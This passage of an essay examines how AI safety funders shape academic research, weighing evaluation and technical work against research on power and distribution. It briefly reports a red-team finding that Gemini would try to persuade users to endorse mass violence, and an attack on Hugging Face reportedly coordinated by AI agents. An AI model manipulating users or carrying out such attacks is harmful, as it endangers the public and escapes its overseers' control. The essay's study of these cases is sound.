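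Brill moved a little, from voting in general to voting about risks from AI. On Myers's scale, this is probably about as far as the drug economist's move from company size to alliances. Brill also moved towards a political question, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Claudine Tinsman, Neff's postdoctoral researcher, did the same when she moved away from technical work, from cyber security to workplaces. Hers is the sharpest change of subject among these six teams.

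Caliskan's case best supports the hypothesis. In 2017 she and two colleagues showed that software trained on ordinary text linked women's names with family and men's names with careers. Her Schmidt project, on motivated reasoning, also concerns a human failing that models pick up. But it is less obviously about who gets hurt, and it fits a funder that had little room for research on bias as such. However, she may have changed topics because the technology changed. The software she studied in 2017 could not write out an argument. The Tech Policy Lab also lists fairness among the project's aims, so she has hardly abandoned the older question.

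Jiang is the most likely case of a call steering an academic towards evaluation. Her statistical methods are old, but applying them to language models seems to be new. However, many statisticians turned to language models after 2022 without help from the Alignment Project, and her one-year grant is small by Myers's standards.

These six people are all established and all won grants, so they are not a fair sample of the academics whom the calls could have affected. An economist who dropped a study of cloud computing prices to write an unsuccessful proposal on AI agents would not appear on any list of awards, even though the call had changed what she worked on.

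### What a lottery could show

The systemic grants may have created an unusual chance to study unsuccessful applicants. The AI Safety Institute had reserved the right to fill part of the shortlist by lot, but did not specify in its award announcement whether it had done so. If it did, the later work of applicants who lost the draw shows what equally strong applicants who won it would have done without the grant.

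If reviewers had judged 80 applications nearly equal and the Institute had drawn 40 of them by lot for the shortlist, a researcher could follow all 80 lead applicants for three or four years and classify their papers by the five-class rule, without knowing who had been drawn. She could then compare the 40 applicants who were drawn with the other 40.

She couldn't simply compare people who got money with people who didn't, because the panel chose the winners from the shortlist on merit. The lottery was fair only between those drawn and those not drawn. If a fifth of the lucky group went on to win grants and nobody in the unlucky group did, any effect of the money would be diluted fivefold in the comparison. She would correct for this with a division:

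effect of a grant = difference between the groups ÷ difference in their funding rates

If evaluation made up 36 per cent of the lucky group's later papers and 30 per cent of the unlucky group's, the difference would be six percentage points. Dividing that by 0.2 would give an effect of 30 percentage points per grant.

A six-point difference could easily be due to chance, however. If similar researchers typically differ by 30 points in the share of their papers that are about evaluation, two groups of 40 will often differ by about seven points by chance. For the test to detect an effect reliably, a grant would have to raise that share by more than 90 points, taking researchers from almost no evaluation papers to almost nothing else. One lottery in one small programme could therefore rule out an enormous effect but not a moderate one. Myers, by comparison, had 4,949 targeted applications to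 work with.

The test would also miss any influence the call had on everybody who applied. If the Swedish result holds for AI, winners and losers would change their research in similar ways, so comparing them would show no effect even though the call had redirected them all. Adding a third group of similar academics who never applied would help, but the lottery wouldn't make them comparable to applicants, because they chose not to apply. Some people would also be among both the winners and the losers, because the rules let a project lead join one other application as a co-lead.

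A larger study could use the reviewers' scores to compare applicants just above and just below the line for the shortlist, who should be nearly as comparable as the winners and losers of a lottery. The same method would work for the Alignment Project, which reportedly drew far more applications. Interviews could add what papers leave out, such as whether an unsuccessful applicant had planned the same study anyway. Researchers would need to treat the answers with some caution, because most people prefer to think that they choose their own questions.

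The applicants' records would be legally difficult to use because the Institute promised to use the personal information in applications only for processing them. A researcher would probably need each applicant's consent to link a name and a score to later publications. Rejected applicants might be less willing to consent, which would bias the comparison.

The Institute could sort the 300 or so applications by their main question and, without asking anyone, publish anonymous totals of how many of each kind were shortlisted and how many won. The totals would show which subjects the Institute had turned down, though not whether the call had changed anybody's research.

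## Is the preference for evaluation and technical work justified?

If funders were right to prefer evaluation and technical work, drawing academics towards it would be a success. Critics of the safety funders disagree with each other. Some want more research on power, some think evaluation gets too much money even compared with other technical work, and some want less research overall and more campaigning.

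### Tests that somebody needs

The AI Security Institute tests models, so it has an obvious reason to fund better tests. Even a good study of corporate power won't help it tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Regulators need better tests too. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most capable models in August 2026. Founders Pledge defends its evaluation grants by arguing that regulators have the authority to test such models "but not yet the means to test for the right risks". Without comparable results, it adds, legal mandates "produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance".

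A good test can also protect the public directly. FAR.AI, one of the charity's grantees, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. Research on who should control Google could not have found this fault. After FAR.AI disclosed it, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

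However, the AI Office has rules to enforce only because legislators had already decided which companies it could inspect and which harms counted. Those were political decisions that legislators could not have settled with better measurements.

The defence fits the Challenge Fund's priorities on safeguards and control, and ARIA's tools for checking software. It fits the systemic grants badly, because Michelle Donelan launched them arguing that the Institute already had ways to evaluate models and should turn to the rest of society. The Institute could largely answer whether testers use what academics produce by listing the grant-funded methods that its own staff have adopted.

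### The count of Open Philanthropy's grants

Some people in AI safety think evaluation takes too much money from other technical work. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a critic of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that 68 per cent of the funder's technical safety grants that year went to evaluations and benchmarks.

The critic took the funder's list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI and removed policy grants, which left $28 million. The critic then sorted these by subject, mostly from their names alone, and warned that there would be errors. Excluding evaluation grants, technical funding fell from about $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the critic projected about $11 million for 2024. The critic worried that society would gain "a great understanding of how / when scary AI systems emerge" and still do nothing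 to prevent them.

One of the funder's grantmakers replied, agreeing with most of the analysis. Many of the year's grants had come from a single call for evaluations, which explains the high share. But the grantmaker pointed out that the public list was incomplete, and argued that evaluations can lead to safeguards because people who see what models can do and how quickly they are improving may be more willing to spend money on controlling them.

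Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety grants for 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than the critic counted, though the two totals may define "technical" differently. Evaluation's share of the larger total would be about 41 per cent if none of the extra money went to evaluation, and about 80 per cent if all of it did. Neither share measures the balance between technical and political research, because the critic excluded policy grants from the count.

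The funder's staff have attributed some of its choices to who was available. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited spending, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He and his colleagues had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

The priorities have since widened. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million across 21 technical areas, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave and reading a model's internal workings. It put tests of capability in a separate call. It also set a high bar for research on "conceptual clarity" about the risks of powerful AI and advised applicants with a choice of areas to avoid that one, although a philosopher probably had most to offer there. The funder admitted that its list was "biased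 toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", which explains the preference but does not justify it.

Its spending has grown enormously, though its published totals cover different things.

| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, critic's count | $28 million by about October | – | – |
| Technical safety, funder's figure | $46 million | $157 million | – |
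| Technical safety, security and field-building, funder's figure | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |

The last row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than Coefficient Giving's entire technical safety spending in 2025. Evaluation still receives large grants. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and tracks progress in AI, received $68 million over three years, some of it for new work on the economics of AI. Without another count like the one from 2024, it isn't clear whether evaluation's share has fallen.

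### Should officials pay for arguments about power?

If a civil servant funds a scholar who favours nationalising AI companies and turns down one who would leave them alone, the civil servant may seem to be taking sides with public money. This worry is reasonable, and Peter Kyle came close to expressing it when he said that the Institute's scientists were not politicians.

The Institute may have a more practical reason to be careful, though it has not stated one. Founders Pledge notes that the British and American institutes test models under voluntary arrangements. If the Institute funded a study that recommended breaking up an AI company, the Institute's testers might find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

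Other public bodies have funded such work. ARIA chose four projects on who should decide about AI risks, and the research councils paid for a project on public voices in AI. Reviewers can judge whether a scholar argues well without endorsing the conclusion, as they do in history and law. Officials also do not avoid every contested subject, since ministers justified both the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund by the contested aim of speeding up the adoption of AI.

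The worry about appearances therefore explains caution at the Institute better than caution elsewhere, and it can't excuse private foundations, which are free to fund research on regulation. The remaining dispute is about values, specifically how far a government should pay people to question its own power and that of the companies it works with.

### Does somebody else pay for it?

Funders can't cover everything, and specialising is often sensible. When Schmidt Sciences excluded governance from its first safety call, it left the subject to its other grants and to other funders. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy referred applicants whose ideas did not fit to its own AI governance call, and listed the Institute's systemic grants among other sources of funding. But that listing was of little use to social scientists, because reviewers had already read the applications for the systemic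 grants in late 2024 and the second phase never opened.

Coefficient Giving's later governance call, which closed in January 2026, was open to academics anywhere. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for projects that help "mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Granted AI lists six areas for the call, including legal liability, international cooperation and the internal policies of AI companies. A lawyer studying liability for AI disasters could have applied, but an economist studying who profits from AI in the absence of a disaster would have struggled to qualify.

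In June 2026 Coefficient Giving went further, setting aside $10–30 million for work on health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call covered policies to help poorer countries adapt to disruption in their labour markets, but did not fund new AI tools. Applicants still had to show a credible path to practical impact, and the emphasis on poorer countries left out the question of who gains in Britain. Even so, a large safety funder is paying for research on distribution, and the top of its range is about the size of the British government's three-year addition to its AI Economics Institute.

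Specialisation was therefore a weak defence in 2024 and 2025, when a British economist of AI had few places to apply for funding, but it has become stronger since. Safety research still receives much more money each year than political and distributive research. Equal budgets would be a poor target, however, because a theorist needs far less money than a laboratory. A better measure would be how many good proposals on each kind of question fail for lack of money, but none of the funders has published those figures.

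### If time is short

Open Philanthropy based its 2025 call on the view that AI might reach human level within a decade and pursue goals that nobody gave it. By 2026 its staff thought human-level AI might arrive sooner. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in his letter that for several years he had half expected progress to slow and had been wrong each time.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a concrete example in favor of funding technical work. OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack over several days, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling AI systems, helped investigate it independently. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Few people can investigate such an incident, and training more takes time.

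But urgency is also a reason to fund policy research. In the same 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to prepare for the chance that, within a few years, AI could automate most of the tasks that knowledge workers do. If that happens, governments will quickly need to know how to tax the gains, support people who lose their jobs and stop a few firms from dictating terms to everyone else. Such research is also slow, which is a reason to begin early.

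The case for putting technical work first also depends on which harms can be reversed. Parliament can correct an unfair division of income later by taxing the winners, but it can't reverse a disaster that kills millions. This is a serious argument, and probably the best one for the preference. Critics can answer that power may be just as hard to take back. A company that controls the only systems able to do most work could be in a good position to block the tax.

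Nobody yet knows the facts that determine how likely each outcome is. Two funders who agreed on all the probabilities could still spend their money differently, because how they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a much more likely loss for particular groups of workers depends on their values.

Speed also affects who makes the decisions. Coefficient Giving now typically needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff also change what applicants propose. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, mentions "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". A small, fast team can respond to a crisis, but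 it gives people from other disciplines few chances to suggest different questions.

### The argument in *Science*

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023, before the Bletchley summit. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce that would become the AI Safety Institute. Lazar and Nelson concluded that the technical agenda was "inadequate to address critical questions" and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.

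Suppose a lender tells an AI system to charge each customer the most they will accept. Engineers could correctly prove that the system follows this instruction perfectly, and customers who don't know how to shop around would be worse off because it does. The harm would come from the instruction, the lender's incentives and the customers' lack of any way to object, all of which a team that studied only the software would miss.

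At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar called for deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Some AI researchers have reached a similar view. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that researchers would like a technical field that is sure to help, so that they needn't worry about how others apply their work, but that no such field exists.

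However, some dangers are technical problems no matter how fair the institutions are. If nobody knows how to stop an AI system from copying itself to other computers, passing a law won't stop it. Lazar and Nelson's argument is a reason to fund both kinds of work, but it doesn't determine how much funding each should get.

The funders' records also reveal a gap in the argument, because a funder can fund the method critics asked for and still leave out the questions about power that made them ask for it. The Institute kept its promise to fund sociotechnical research through its systemic grants, and half the projects study AI in workplaces, courts and public bodies, but none of them had a political or distributive main question.

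Some campaigners think that the word "safety" is part of the problem. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined it broadly enough to include threats to communities and vulnerable people. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even her speech tied policy firmly to "safe AI". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives the example of American limits on the supply of advanced chips, which count as a safety measure although they may increase the danger, through tension with China, as much as they reduce it. Calling the limits a safety measure can hide the foreign policy question of whether they are worth the risk.

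Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They acknowledge past conflict between the communities but find a good deal of overlap in the outcomes people want, and they propose research areas that treat AI systems as parts of larger social systems. One co-author, Aviv Ovadya, leads ARIA's project on public deliberation. ARIA came closest to putting this position into practice, though only in one small strand of its programme.

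### Who chooses what to measure?

A mathematical result from AI safety research supports the critics. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Mennell considered a person who cares about several things and a machine that pursues only the ones that are easy to measure. They showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad for the person because it takes resources from the others.

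A simplified example shows why. Suppose a driver's day has ten hours to divide between deliveries, *d*, and rest, *r*, and that the value of the day is

value = ln *d* + ln *r*, where *d* + *r* = 10

Because of the logarithms, each lost hour of rest lowers the value more when there is little rest left. Five hours of each gives the highest value, about 3.2. Software that measures only deliveries will push *d* upwards. The value is 2.2 at nine hours of deliveries and about −2.3 at 9.99 hours. As rest approaches zero, the value falls without limit, while the software's score keeps improving.

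At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Mennell gave the result a political reading. If the deliveries matter to the company and everything else matters to the driver, the mathematics stays the same, but the driver bears the whole loss. People whose interests nobody measures end up worse off than before, rather than just missing the system's benefits. By this argument, choosing what to measure also means choosing whose interests count.

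Members of the audience questioned how well the result applies to real systems, since it assumes that the measured and unmeasured things are independent. If exhausted drivers crash and deliver less, software that measures only deliveries will still give them some rest. A grant programme also exerts much weaker pressure than a machine that optimises continuously. The result is a reason to measure more things, including those that matter to people with little influence, not an argument against measurement.

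British ministers made a political choice of this kind when they dropped bias from the Institute's remit and kept fraud and cyber-attacks, even though researchers can measure bias. Members of the public can help make such choices too. The AI company Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let a representative sample of 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a language model and propose new ones. Their list differed significantly from the company's own. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. People at the workshop asked whether accepting only widely supported rules would favour the majority. A similar discussion, about a study at Google DeepMind, raised the question of whether a private company should run democratic processes at all, which measuring a model's bias can't settle.

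### Money from AI companies

OpenAI pledged about a fifth of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, and the Institute's rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also announces grants from an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists universities including Illinois, for evaluating AI agents' ability to attack computers, and Toronto, for studying how sanctions regulate groups of language models.

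Larger sums are on the way. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that relies partly on guesswork, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's AI resilience team. Berger also expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new donors, and some of them will presumably have made their money from the companies that safety researchers test.

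The worry doesn't require anybody to be dishonest. If a drug company pays most of the costs of the institute that tests its drugs, the scientists there know that next year's salaries depend on the company. Even if the company never interferes, an honest scientist who suspects that a popular drug does more harm than good may work on another project first.

Companies can fairly reply that they have money, models and computing power that universities lack, and that everyone gains if AI systems do what people intend. The interests of companies and the public overlap a great deal in alignment research, but much less on whether a company should be allowed to build a system at all.

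The funders' records give only modest support to the worry about company influence. The call that Schmidt Sciences issued with Google DeepMind in 2026 excluded research on the concentration of power, an exclusion that would suit Google. But Schmidt Sciences had already excluded governance from its first safety call in 2024, before Google DeepMind was a partner, so the company's influence isn't needed to explain the exclusion. The public can't check for such influence in the Alignment Project, because the government has not published the projects or which funder paid for each. Publishing both would take little work and would show whether company money went to different subjects from public money. Deciding how much dependence on company money is acceptable would still require a judgement about values, as it does in medicine.

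### Research or campaigning?

Some people who campaign for AI laws have a different complaint. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund estimated that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate. On this view, academics have already proposed plenty of good policies, but too few people are drafting them as bills and persuading legislators to pass them.

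The critic blamed the backgrounds of the people who award the grants. Using public profiles of staff at five large safety donors, the critic counted the equivalent of 19 people with a research background and five with political advocacy experience. Someone with a few years of advocacy counted as half an advocate, and someone with about a year counted as 15 per cent of one. The critic also complained that these donors judge proposals informally, whereas many ordinary charities publish a scoring system and apply it to every applicant.

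The count depends heavily on definitions. It included work at a Washington think tank as research, even though many think tanks exist to influence officials. The critic had lost a grant and so had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

Donors have since moved in the critic's direction. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington. In the first half of 2026, about a third of the money that Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave to frontier AI projects went to coordination, polling and press work instead of evaluation. Most of it went to coordination, because AI policy organisations had been duplicating each other's work and disagreeing in public. The charity funded the polling and press work because it feared that politicians could quickly dismantle British safety institutions that had taken years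 to build.

The criticism hardly applies to the British public funders. A government department can't sensibly pay campaigners to lobby it, so the Institute and ARIA had to choose between kinds of research. Private donors can fund campaigns as well as research, and people who agree that power matters are divided over which deserves more money. A scholar influenced by Lazar and Nelson would want more research on who should control AI, while a campaigner would expect most of that research to go unread.

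Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers could trace which provisions of the main AI laws of the past few years came from academic papers, which from campaigns and which from neither, and this would be a better guide than counting staff. But paying for a campaign is a more direct use of wealth than paying for a book, and people who think rich donors already have too much influence over AI will object to funding campaigns even if they work.
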